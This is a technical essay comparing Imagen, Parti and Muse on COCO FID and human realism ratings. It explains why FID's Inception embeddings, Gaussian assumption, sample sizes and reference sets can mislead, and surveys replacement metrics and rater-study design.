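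After further training on COCO's photographs and captions (finetuning), the largest Parti model scored 3.22. That is close to the 2.47 for real COCO photographs, but much of the improvement may come from learning what COCO pictures look like. The retrieval system that Yu and colleagues built for comparison, which returns existing images instead of generating new ones, scored 17.97 with images from Parti's training data and 6.82 with COCO's training photographs. Better rendering cannot explain that 11-point improvement, because the system rendered nothing. Make-A-Scene, an autoregressive model from Meta, similarly scored 11.84 without COCO in its training data and 7.55 with it. Finetuned and zero-shot scores are therefore not comparable.

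### Why the near-tie does not rank the methods

Parti's lead over Imagen is 0.04 points, or about half a percent, and neither paper gives a margin of error. Even a reliable lead would be hard to attribute to autoregression, because the systems differ in many other ways.

| | Imagen | Parti, largest model | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used at 256×256 | 2.6 billion, plus a 4.6-billion text encoder | 20 billion, plus a 0.6-billion tokenizer | 3 billion in the main network, plus a 4.6-billion text encoder |
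| Training data | About 860 million captioned images | About 800 million captioned images and 4 billion labeled ones | 460 million captioned images |
| Examples processed in training | 5.1 billion | 3.7 billion | 0.5 to 0.8 billion |
| Guidance for the FID test | 1.35, and 8.0 when enlarging | 1.2 | Several settings tried, chosen value not stated |
| Choice of images | Random samples | Best of 16 | No selection mentioned |

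The number of examples processed is the batch size times the number of training steps. The figure for Muse is a range because Chang and colleagues give 1 million steps in one place and 1.5 million in another.

The ranking depends on which of these differences one adjusts for, and none of the comparisons holds everything else fixed. At about 3 billion parameters, Parti scores 8.10, behind both Muse and Imagen, but that count leaves out the large text encoder that Muse and Imagen each have. Muse looks best for the amount of training, since it processed at most 15% as many examples as Imagen and still scored within 0.61 points of it.

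Guidance alone can change FID by more than the systems differ. In Make-A-Scene, adding guidance lowered FID from 14.45 to 7.55. Imagen's guidance weight of 1.35 is close to Parti's 1.2, but a given weight may affect noise predictions and tokens differently. Saharia and colleagues (Imagen) and Yu and colleagues (Parti) each report their main result at a single setting. Chang and colleagues (Muse) tried many combinations of guidance, sampling temperature (how random the choice of tokens is) and other settings. If they reported the combination with the best FID, Muse would have a small advantage over a system with less tuning.

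Yu and colleagues used reranking for all the Parti scores, so its effect on the FID of 7.23 is unknown. Reranking could lower FID by removing failed images, or raise it by favoring typical images and so reducing variety.

The tests themselves also differed in smaller ways. Saharia and colleagues compared their images with the full validation set of about 40,000 photographs, while Yu and colleagues used 30,000. Such details may have little effect, but even a small effect could matter when the scores are only 0.04 apart.

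Published FID scores for the original DALL-E vary widely, though they are supposedly comparable. The Imagen and Muse papers list 17.89, the Parti paper lists about 28, and Gafni and colleagues list 34.60, which may be because they trained their own version of DALL-E. The 17.89 and 28 figures still differ by about ten points, more than the gap between Imagen and GLIDE.

FID scores also depend on image resolution and the dataset used. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) reports a zero-shot FID-30K of 6.201 for a diffusion model with only 341 million parameters. That would put it at the top of the table above, but the test used 64×64 images, which have very little fine detail to get wrong. The Muse paper's lowest score, 6.06, comes from a 900-million-parameter version trained and tested on CC3M, another collection of captioned images, rather than on COCO.

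### FID and CLIP score

FID does not check whether an image matches its own prompt. If a model generated all 30,000 pictures correctly and then shuffled them among the captions, its FID would not change. Researchers therefore often report a CLIP score as well, an automatic measure of image-text alignment. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, which *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, writes as producing embeddings $z_{\text{img}}$ and $z_{\text{txt}}$. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

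$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{z_{\text{img}} \cdot z_{\text{txt}}}{\lVert z_{\text{img}} \rVert\,\lVert z_{\text{txt}} \rVert}$$

A higher score means a closer match, and researchers average it over all the test images. The scores for Imagen and Muse are around 0.3, so differences of a few hundredths can matter. Saharia and colleagues note that CLIP is bad at counting, so a picture with the wrong number of dogs may still score well.

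Past a certain point, a stronger guidance weight usually raises a model's CLIP score but makes its FID worse. To show this, researchers generate images from the same model at a series of guidance weights and plot FID against CLIP score. Saharia and colleagues used 13 weights from 1 to 10. One model is clearly better than another only if it has a lower FID at the same CLIP score, or a higher CLIP score at the same FID.

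A single FID therefore reflects one guidance weight, usually one that favors FID. Imagen's 7.27 comes from a weight of 1.35 in its first network, near the weak end of the range. Saharia and colleagues generally preferred larger weights for their images, so the images used to compute the record score probably followed their prompts less closely than the ones people admired in the paper.

It is unclear whether Muse achieved its FID of 7.88 and its CLIP score of 0.32 with the same sampling setting. The abstract says that the model achieves the first "along with" the second, which suggests that it did. But the paper also describes a sweep over sampling settings, and its text never says that one setting produced both numbers, so they could come from opposite ends of the resulting curve.

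Chang and colleagues report a CLIP score for Imagen of 0.29 at an FID of about 20, and about 0.27 at its best FID of 7.27. If a single setting gave Muse both its FID of 7.88 and its CLIP score of 0.32, Muse matched prompts considerably better than Imagen at a similar FID. If not, the 0.32 should be compared with Imagen's 0.29, and Muse's FID at that setting could be much worse than 7.88. The Imagen figures are approximate, since Chang and colleagues took the 0.27 from a published curve. The detailed curves in the Imagen paper use 10,000 images instead of 30,000, which tends to raise FID.

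### COCO FID in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report COCO FID, mostly for small experimental models. *CoRe* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and the University of Illinois, reported a score of 10.10 in November 2026 for a 383-million-parameter model. That is slightly better than the 750-million-parameter Parti model of 2022, though the two tests may differ in the ways described above. *WaDi* (2026), on single-step image generation, also uses 30,000 COCO images, and adds CLIP score, separate measures of fidelity and diversity, and a program that predicts human preferences. *One Layer Is Enough* (2025) still lists Imagen and Parti in its COCO table, with their sizes and training data beside their scores, which makes the near-tie harder to misread.

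*Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports scores of 19.34 and 18.74 for two small models but argues that the test favors models whose training data resembles COCO. Three quarters of the two models' training pairs had long captions, averaging 100 tokens, while COCO captions average 17. Some of the other training images were artistic and stylized, while COCO consists mainly of photographs. The paper does not test how much these differences affected the scores, but the explanation fits the large improvements that Parti and Make-A-Scene made by training on COCO.

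These models show that researchers still commonly use COCO FID, often listing a small model's score beside results from 2022. None of them is a leading commercial image generator, so they don't show whether the companies behind those generators still report it. Comparisons with older results are most useful when researchers test every model the same way themselves, as Sui and colleagues did for the released models they evaluated.

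## Whether FID measures realism

FID is at best a rough guide to realism, and it has sometimes ranked images in the opposite order to people. The argument for trusting it depends on three assumptions. A low FID means that the embeddings of the generated images have nearly the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. If the embeddings are Gaussian, they must then have nearly the same distribution. If they also capture what people see in a picture, the two sets of pictures should look alike. And if the samples are large enough, the match is not an accident of which images the researchers used.

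All three premises are doubtful. The argument also depends on the reference photographs being representative of photographs in general. A simple way to check this is to compute FID for real photographs.

### Real photographs with bad scores

The existing images returned by Parti's retrieval system had an FID of 17.97 on COCO, against 7.23 for Parti's generated images, although raters found the retrieved images slightly more realistic than the generated ones. Random photographs from COCO's training set scored 2.47.

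One reason is that the system often returned the same picture for similar captions. Suppose the embeddings of five real photographs are the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a retrieval system returns −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Every picture is real and the mean has not changed, but the variance has fallen from 2 to 0.4. The distance is therefore $(\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{0.4})^2 \approx 0.61$.

The other reason is the source of the pictures. When the system chose from COCO's own training photographs, it scored 6.82, which was 4.35 points above the score for random ones, mainly because of which photographs it chose and how often it repeated them. When it chose from Parti's training images instead, which were much more varied and probably included some drawings, its score rose by another 11.15 points.

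A generator can benefit from the same effect. On a version of COCO with longer captions, an older GAN trained on that collection scored 14.12, while Parti, which was not, scored 15.97. Parti's developers found its pictures much more realistic and warned against relying on FID alone. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (Seri, Malnick and Avidan, November 2026) lowered FID by shifting a model's starting noise slightly towards an average of existing images that suited the prompt. With COCO photographs, one model's score fell from 29.51 to 21.06. With a collection of paintings as both source and reference, it fell from 74.34 to 32.07, and here a lower FID meant the output looked more like paintings. The method also used stronger guidance than the original model, so the retrieved images may not explain the whole improvement.

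Generated images can score better than real ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 compared with its training photographs. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, although people can still clearly tell their images from photographs.

### What the embeddings leave out

Inception-v3 learned to sort about a million ImageNet photographs, most of them showing one prominent object, into 1,000 classes. A detail that doesn't help with this task may barely affect the embedding, even if a viewer would notice it at once. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped the parts of a picture that most affect FID. These were typically outside the face in portraits and usually a single object in pictures of bedrooms.

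FID responds to simple damage such as blur. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) tested damage closer to a generator's own mistakes. They converted images made by Muse into tokens, gave each token a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, and decoded the result. The pictures were visibly worse, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, went further and searched for image damage that improves FID. They trained a single noise pattern to apply to every image from a finished generator, solely to lower FID. The score fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance, but developers who keep every change that lowers FID could gradually move their generator towards it.

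### When the mean and covariance match

The FID formula gives zero for a coin toss of −1 or 1 and a standard bell curve, but the true Fréchet distance between them is larger. It comes from pairing the points of one distribution with those of the other as cheaply as possible, where the cost is the average squared distance between partners:

$$d^2(P, Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\, \lVert x - y \rVert^2$$

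Here $\gamma$ ranges over all possible pairings. The cheapest one pairs the positive half of the bell curve with 1 and the negative half with −1, which costs

$$\mathbb{E}\,(|x| - 1)^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.40$$

The FID formula gives the true distance between two distributions when both are Gaussian. Otherwise it gives only a lower bound, which can be zero even when the distributions differ.

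Inception embeddings are not Gaussian. The network is trained to separate 1,000 classes, so its embeddings should form clusters. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard statistical tests to the embeddings of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected a Gaussian shape with near certainty. With so many images, the tests would also reject a slight, harmless departure, so they do not show how much the error matters. The researchers therefore built a two-dimensional example in which four clusters move further apart while their overall mean and covariance stay the same, and the FID formula gave zero throughout.

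*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) gives an extreme case with actual images. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 other ImageNet photographs scored 58.6. Chen also proves that for any distribution of embeddings that vary at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between the two is zero.

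The noise images were deliberately optimized, so they show what FID can miss rather than what it usually misses. The small sample also favored the noise images, because the real photographs came from the same collection as the reference set and their score of 58.6 is therefore almost entirely sampling error.

### How many images are enough

The covariance matrix of 2,048-dimensional embeddings has about 2.1 million distinct entries. An estimate from 512 images will be poor because it has zero variance in at least 1,537 orthogonal directions.

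Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, used only real photographs to measure how sample size affects FID. They drew random subsets of ImageNet's training set and compared each with the full set of 1.2 million. FID was 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000, and 0.85 with 50,000. In a test of Stable Diffusion on COCO, Jayasumana and colleagues found that a reliable FID required more than 20,000 images. Some researchers still use fewer. Seri and colleagues used 5,000, and Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), used 10,000 to compare combinations of diffusion models on pictures of faces.

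Using the same number of images for every model removes only part of the problem, because the size of the error depends on the model and can change the ranking. Scores also vary from one sample to the next. Vashist and colleagues measured ImageNet models three times each, using 100,000 new images each time, and found that the standard deviation of FID was as high as 0.08. Parti's lead over Imagen, measured with 30,000 images, was 0.04.

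### The Muse experiment

Jayasumana and colleagues also tested FID against human judgment, using two versions of the same Muse model. The full version took the usual 24 and 8 steps for its two grids of tokens. They deliberately made the other version's pictures worse by stopping it after 20 and 3 steps. Both versions used the same random seeds so that the two pictures in each pair would have the same content and match the prompt equally well. For each of the 1,633 prompts in PartiPrompts, three raters chose the picture that looked better, and a version won if at least two raters chose it.

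| | Full Muse | Early-stopped Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID was better for the version that raters rejected. So was KID (Kernel Inception Distance), which uses the same embeddings but does not assume that they are Gaussian. A shortage of images can't explain the result, because a variant of FID that estimates the score for an infinitely large sample gave 20.16 for the full version and 17.19 for the other. These FID scores are all much worse than the 7.88 in the original Muse paper, probably in part because the Muse model tested here was trained on different data.

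The experiment has two limitations. The raters judged pictures made from PartiPrompts, while the distances come from COCO captions. The raters also chose the picture that looked better, which is not quite the same as more realistic. Neither limitation seems enough to explain such a lopsided result, especially as the same mismatch appeared within a single run, where the pictures visibly improved over the eight steps on the large grid while their FID got worse.

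The last row of the table is the replacement that the researchers proposed. CMMD (CLIP maximum mean discrepancy) uses CLIP embeddings, which come from a network trained on 400 million captioned images, and compares them without assuming any particular shape. If $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of two random generated images, and $y$ and $y'$ those of two random real ones,

$$\text{CMMD} = 1000\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]\big), \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

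with $\sigma = 10$. The function $k$ measures similarity. It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms measure how similar the images are within each set, and the third measures how similar they are across the two sets. If both sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel out. For the coin toss and the bell curve, with $\sigma = 1$, the expression in brackets is 0.568 + 0.577 − 1.101 = 0.044, so this measure detects the difference that FID misses.

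CMMD agreed with the raters and improved at each of the eight Muse steps. It also improved over the last five of 100 steps in Stable Diffusion, where FID got worse in the last two. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the tokens with random ones, CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. It also gave consistent values even for small samples. But most of these tests compare better and worse versions of the same model's images. Researchers mostly use FID to rank different models, which is harder.

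### Forty-one models and human judges

Stein and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, each trained on ImageNet, CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of objects), FFHQ (faces) or LSUN (bedrooms). More than 1,000 paid participants viewed generated and training images one at a time and judged whether each was real, giving 207,000 responses in total. The researchers then compared 17 automatic metrics with the human error rate, the share of images that people misclassified.

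Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four image collections and tied with GANs on faces, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Except on the collection of tiny images, none of the common metrics correlated strongly with the human error rate when they used Inception embeddings. The researchers then kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels or captions. The resulting metric, FD-DINOv2, removed most of the disagreement with human judgments.

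When computed on the same embeddings, distances that assume a Gaussian distribution ranked the models almost identically to distances that don't. For ordinary generators, poor embeddings therefore seem to be a bigger problem than the Gaussian assumption, even though that assumption is easier to refute.

FID is meant to measure diversity as well as realism, and people who see one image at a time cannot judge diversity, so a GAN might deserve its better score if it produced a wider range of pictures. Stein and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a set contains. Within each class, a GAN called GigaGAN matched the diversity of the training data much less closely than most diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. They also found that participants were not simply calling unusual photographs fake.

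FD-DINOv2 did better in a related case. Strong guidance made one diffusion model's images more convincing to people but less varied, and the model's FD-DINOv2 score got worse, as it should when a metric includes diversity. The researchers caution that FD-DINOv2 still gives more weight to realism than to diversity. They also measured diversity with DINOv2 embeddings, so the check is not fully independent of the metric they recommend. The study does not cover large text-to-image systems, because each model was trained on only one dataset.

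### Replacements and their own failures

FD-DINOv2 still compares only means and covariances, so, like FID, it gives zero for different distributions that match on both. KID also compares third moments, which measure lopsidedness, but Chen points out that it gives zero when those match too. The coin toss and the bell curve are both symmetric, so the KID between them is also zero.

Vashist and colleagues propose measuring realism and diversity separately. Their Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. They used DINOv2 embeddings to compute both measures for models that generate ImageNet pictures from class labels. Lower is better in every column.

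| Model | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, diffusion, 250 steps | 1.92 | 108.55 | 58.00 |
| StyleGAN-XL, GAN | 2.09 | 318.00 | 76.17 |
| Priming-L, one step | 0.93 | 88.12 | 60.66 |
| JiT-H, diffusion, 99 steps | 1.65 | 79.93 | 56.58 |
| JiT-H, one step, trained to lower FID | 0.39 | 124.22 | 61.71 |

The first two models are close on FID but far apart on the other measures. Priming-L beats DiT-XL/2 on FID and FD-DINOv2 but loses on Chamfer-Fidelity. Vashist and colleagues treat this as evidence against FD-DINOv2, but human ratings would be needed to tell which metric is right. Their own measure, Chamfer-Fidelity, can also favor generated images over real ones. With Inception embeddings, a one-step generator scored 10.50, better than the 10.59 for real photographs. If a generator produces mostly typical pictures, they may well be closer to their nearest real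 neighbors than an unusual photograph is.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when a generator is trained directly on FID, using a practical method developed by Yang and colleagues. The resulting model has a far lower FID than the original JiT-H but does worse on both other measures. Part of the decline may come from generating images in one step instead of 99. The researchers also trained models on newer embeddings, and those models produced better-looking images despite a worse FID.

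They therefore suggest a metric that combines six kinds of embeddings. For each kind, they divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of ImageNet's validation photographs, then average the six ratios. Real photographs score 1 by definition, a reference point that FID lacks. Their best model scored 1.89, so by this measure a clear gap remains between generated images and photographs.

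Using more embeddings makes the metric harder, but not impossible, to exploit. Gao and colleagues trained a model to lower its Inception distance and tracked a second distance that used CLIP embeddings. Over one stretch of training, the Inception distance improved by 29.4% while the CLIP distance worsened by 8.5%. They argue that any fixed list of embeddings fails to penalize some errors, so they train an additional network alongside the generator to find the remaining differences. This helps with training, but a measure that changes with every generator would be a poor basis for comparing them.

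Chen's alternative, ZID, combines six statistics about how similar the images are within each set. It also tests whether the difference between the sets is larger than chance would produce, and can indicate whether the generated set has too little or too much variety. The optimized noise scored 17.2 on ZID, far worse than the 0.86 for real photographs. ZID scores are comparable only when the sample size, embeddings and reference set are the same, so researchers could not copy them from one paper to another without checking that these match.

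*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings by projecting them onto many random lines. On each line, it pairs the points as closely as possible, which is easy in one dimension, and then averages the results. For the coin toss and the bell curve, this gives the correct 0.40. The paper also tests several metrics against human ratings of image quality. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that a metric orders the images exactly as people do.

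| Metric | Images from ten generators | Deliberately damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| KID | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| CMMD | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| APEX with CLIP | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| APEX with DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

On generated images, the metrics with newer embeddings did much better than FID and KID. APEX and CMMD scored the same when both used CLIP, which again suggests that the embeddings matter more than the distance. FID did best on the damaged images, so it remains useful for detecting blur or compression.

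The results for generated images are weak evidence, though. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation was calculated from only about 20 groups of images. The highest correlation, 0.75, was for LPIPS, a measure designed to compare two versions of the same picture. Here it compared each generated image with an unrelated photograph, which should reveal little about quality.

Better embeddings and distances also don't settle which reference photographs to use. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 steps, and compared them with six reference collections. More steps generally improved the images, according to a program that predicts human preferences. FID also improved with a collection of faces as the reference, but it got worse with COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K (another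 collection of everyday photographs). With these more varied collections, FID followed the diversity of the generated images more closely than their realism. This may help explain why FID favored the early-stopped Muse, since that comparison used COCO.

The direction of the trend also depended on the reference collection when Lee and Pak used KID or FD-DINOv2. They tested only one generator and used a program to rate quality, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. They advise using FID with a narrow collection, such as faces, or reporting how varied the reference collection is. A collection of faces may make the score more dependable, but it cannot show whether a text-to-image model produces realistic streets, animals or food.

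## How human raters judge realism

Researchers check FID against human ratings, but those ratings also depend on how they are collected. A rater's answer can change with the wording of the question, the image shown alongside, and the care the rater takes. On everyday scenes, raters in 2022 and 2023 still found photographs more realistic than generated images. These raters did not compare Imagen, Parti and Muse with one another, so their ratings do not show which of the three looks most real.

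### Comparing two images or scoring one

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two images and picks the more realistic one. A model's preference rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose its image. Alternatively, a rater sees one image and scores its realism, usually from 1 to 5.

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) weighed pairwise comparisons against rating scales before designing their own test. Comparisons are easier for raters and tend to produce more consistent answers. But a model's preference rate depends on which model it is compared with, and a strong competitor one year may be useless as a baseline the next. Ratings don't depend on a competitor, so in principle researchers can use them to compare models tested years apart. However, ratings are noisier because raters have to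 decide for themselves what a 3 means, and their standards may also drift as they see more generated images.

Including real photographs helps with both comparisons and rating scales. In a comparison, they provide a baseline that does not go out of date. On a scale, they show how the same raters score real images.

Comparisons also differ in whether they allow ties. When raters have to choose, those who see no difference guess at random. Suppose 20% of raters prefer image A, 20% prefer image B and 60% see no difference. A forced choice would give each image about 50%, the same result as if half the raters strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B. An "indifferent" option separates the two cases, but the resulting percentages can't be compared with those from a forced choice.

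### Imagen against the original photographs

Saharia and colleagues drew 200 random captions from COCO. For each caption, raters saw the photograph it describes and Imagen's picture, and were asked, "Which image is more photorealistic (looks more real)?" The researchers mixed in control questions and kept only the answers of raters who got at least 80% of those right. This left 73 ratings per image, or about 14,600 in total.

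Raters chose Imagen's picture over a real photograph as the more realistic one in 39.5% of cases. If both looked equally real, each would be chosen about half the time. A rate well above 50% would mean that the generated pictures fit people's idea of a photograph better than actual photographs do.

Very different sets of images could produce the same average preference rate. If 79% of Imagen's pictures were indistinguishable from photographs and the other 21% lost every time, the rate would be 0.79 × 50% = 39.5%. It could also be 39.5% if every picture looked slightly less real than its photograph. A model of the first kind would be far more useful to someone who can pick out the good images, but Saharia and colleagues published only the average.

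The paper gives 39.5% in its table of results and 39.2% in its text, a difference too small to matter. The table's margin of 0.75 points is close to the 95% margin for 14,600 independent choices. But the choices were not independent, because dozens of raters judged each pair, and a different set of 200 captions would have given a somewhat different result. If the rate varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of captions alone would add a standard error of $25/\sqrt{200} \approx 1.8$ points, or a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. Imagen would still be clearly below parity with that margin.

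Without captions containing words such as "man", "girls" or "spectators", the rate rose to 43.9% (43.6% in the text). The rise of 4.4 points understates Imagen's difficulty with people, because the original figure already averages captions with and without them. If 40% of the captions mentioned people, for example, the rate on those captions would have been

$$\frac{39.5 - 0.6 \times 43.9}{0.4} \approx 33\%$$

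In the DrawBench comparisons of Imagen with other models, each rater saw eight random images from each of two models and chose the set "of higher quality" or said they were indifferent, then did the same for alignment. Raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on quality in all 11 prompt categories, but on alignment in only 7. Showing eight images rather than one gives raters some idea of how often a model fails. But "quality" is vaguer than "photorealistic", and some DrawBench prompts are for paintings, so this test is weaker evidence of photorealism than the one on COCO. The DrawBench test also had no control questions.

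### Parti against retrieved images

Yu and colleagues tested Parti on 1,000 COCO captions. Five raters judged each pair of images without knowing which system had produced which. They chose the image of higher quality, by which the researchers generally meant the more realistic one, and Parti won a caption if at least three raters chose its image. The raters were contractors paid by the hour, and they were fluent but non-native speakers of English.

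Raters judged Parti's image more realistic than the existing image returned by the retrieval system for 45.2% of the captions. With 1,000 captions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall from 50%. Parti won 91.7% of the comparisons with XMC-GAN, an older generator trained on COCO, but this is weak evidence that its images were close to photographs, since it still lost to the retrieved images.

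The XMC-GAN result is another reason to be cautious about FID. Yu and colleagues chose the model because it had the best FID of any publicly available model with images for the same captions. Its score of 9.33 was only 2.1 points behind Parti's, yet raters preferred Parti's images more than nine times in ten.

### Why 45.2% and 39.5% cannot be ranked

It is tempting to conclude that Parti came closer to photographs than Imagen did. But the two tests differed in almost every respect.

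| | Imagen | Parti |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The photograph the caption describes | The closest match among about 4 billion training images |
| Question | Which image is more photorealistic | Which image is of higher quality |
| Raters | Screened with control questions | Contractors, no screening mentioned |
| Generated image | Random sample | Best of 16 |
| What the percentage counts | Single choices | Captions won by a majority of five raters |

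Several of these differences probably helped Parti. A retrieved image may be a drawing or a photograph of something slightly different, which makes it easier to beat than the original. A question about quality may favor a clean generated picture over a slightly blurry snapshot. Choosing the best of 16 images removes some obvious failures.

The effect of the counting rule could go either way. If each of five raters independently chooses the generated image with probability $p$, the majority chooses it with probability

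$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ were 0.395 for every pair, Imagen would win 31% of captions by majority. Suppose instead that each rater had a 60% chance of choosing Imagen's picture for 66% of the captions and no chance of choosing it for the rest. Imagen's share of individual choices would still be about 39.6%, but it would win 45% of captions by majority, almost exactly Parti's result. The counting rule alone could therefore account for the whole gap between the two systems, or make a larger gap look smaller.

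### Muse and the objection to realism ratings

Muse's developers ran no human test of realism, and they explained why. They had compared Muse with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on PartiPrompts, asking five raters per prompt which image matched the caption better. Muse won 70.6% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion 25.4%, with no majority on the rest. They argued that this difference in alignment made a question about realism unfair. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

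1. A rater who has to say which image is more realistic judges only the picture, and has no reason to penalize it for ignoring the prompt.
2. A model that ignores its prompts can return the same image every time, and that one image may be very realistic.
3. A model that follows its prompts has to depict whatever they describe, including scenes that are hard to render.
4. The model that ignores its prompts would therefore win almost every comparison.
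5. So the question is only fair between models that follow their prompts about equally well, and Muse and Stable Diffusion did not.

The argument works as a thought experiment, since a program that answered every prompt with the same excellent photograph of a dog would do very well on realism and be useless. Its last step is weak, however, because Stable Diffusion does not return the same image every time. At most, it gains something by leaving out the awkward parts of a prompt, and the argument includes no estimate of how much. The supposed bias would also have worked against Muse, so a win for Muse would have been convincing despite it, and only a loss would have been hard to interpret.

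Parti's retrieval results offer a rough test of the first premise, that raters disregard the prompt when judging realism. Like the imagined model, the retrieval system returns existing images, whether or not they fit the prompt well. If raters did disregard the prompt, the system's poor matches should not have affected its results on realism.

| Share of prompts won by retrieved images against Parti | Better match | More realistic |
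|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 44.8% | 54.8% |
| PartiPrompts | 24.1% | 36.8% |

On the harder prompts, the retrieved images lost 21 points on alignment and 18 on realism. If the objection were right, we would expect something closer to the opposite, since Parti had stranger scenes to render while the retrieval system could still return finished images. Yu and colleagues report that raters preferred Parti on realism for all 11 kinds of difficulty and for every subject except abstract concepts and indoor scenes. Drawings among the retrieved images may explain part of this, but probably not all, since raters preferred Parti even for subjects such as food and animals.

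Raters probably penalize a mismatch between image and prompt, at least when the question is vague. Raters in the Parti study judged quality and alignment for the same pair, so a picture of the wrong thing could easily have seemed worse on both. If so, the bias favors the model that follows its prompts better, which is the opposite of the bias Muse's developers feared.

Raters can also judge realism separately from how well an image matches its caption. Otani and colleagues asked raters to score images generated from COCO captions from 1 to 5 on each. Of the four models tested, a small public version of GLIDE scored lowest on alignment with the caption (2.96) but second highest on realism (2.56). LAFITE, a GAN, came second on alignment (3.73) and last on realism (1.77). If a mismatch with the caption had strongly affected the realism scores, GLIDE should have scored much lower on realism.

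Whichever way the bias runs, researchers can reduce it by comparing images that fit the prompt equally well. They can compare a photograph with an image generated from the same caption. Imagen's COCO test did this, and raters gave its images almost the same alignment score as the photographs, so the bias hardly affects the 39.5% result. Researchers can also generate both images from the same random seeds, as in Muse's early-stopping test, but this works only for versions of a single model. For different models, Muse's developers suggest comparing realism only between those with similar alignment. A less drastic option would be to keep only the pairs in which raters say both images match the prompt, but this would remove many of the hardest prompts, so the result would apply only to scenes that both models can handle.

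### How much depends on the raters

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, including those on Imagen and Parti. Only 20 used human raters. Four stated how many ratings each image received, and none reported how much the raters agreed.

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters agree no more than they would by answering at random. In a pilot study with 100 photographs and 100 Stable Diffusion images, a general question about quality with standard labels gave an alpha of 0.18. When the researchers asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and described each of the five options specifically, it rose to 0.39. That is still modest, but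 a change of wording had doubled it.

The choice of raters mattered even more. The researchers recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and repeated the pilot with stricter requirements each time. Every rater had to be an adult willing to see potentially offensive content.

| Further requirements | Alpha | Median seconds per task | Stable Diffusion | Photographs |
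|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and a high approval rate | 0.11 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, plus a short test | 0.37 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Amazon's "Master" status for good workers | 0.53 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The last two columns are average realism scores out of 5. The first group rated Stable Diffusion 3.81, on the "real" side of the scale, while the Masters rated it 2.65, on the "AI-generated" side. The gap between photographs and generated images was 0.97 for the first group and 1.93 for the Masters. The first group also worked fastest and agreed least, so many of its members were probably not looking closely.

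Inattention would also distort a side-by-side test by pulling every preference rate towards 50%. If attentive raters chose a model's images over photographs 30% of the time, but a fifth of raters answered at random, the result would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%. A model that loses to photographs therefore looks better with careless raters. This is a good reason to use control questions like those in the Imagen test, and to be cautious about results without them.

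The number of prompts also matters. Otani and colleagues scored four models on 1,000 COCO captions, then repeatedly drew smaller random samples to see whether the ranking held. They conclude in one place that a consistent ranking takes more than 100 captions, and in another that it takes more than 500. Many papers in their survey had used fewer than 100 images per model. Imagen's 200 captions were enough to show a clear gap between its images and photographs, but might not have been enough to rank models with similar realism.

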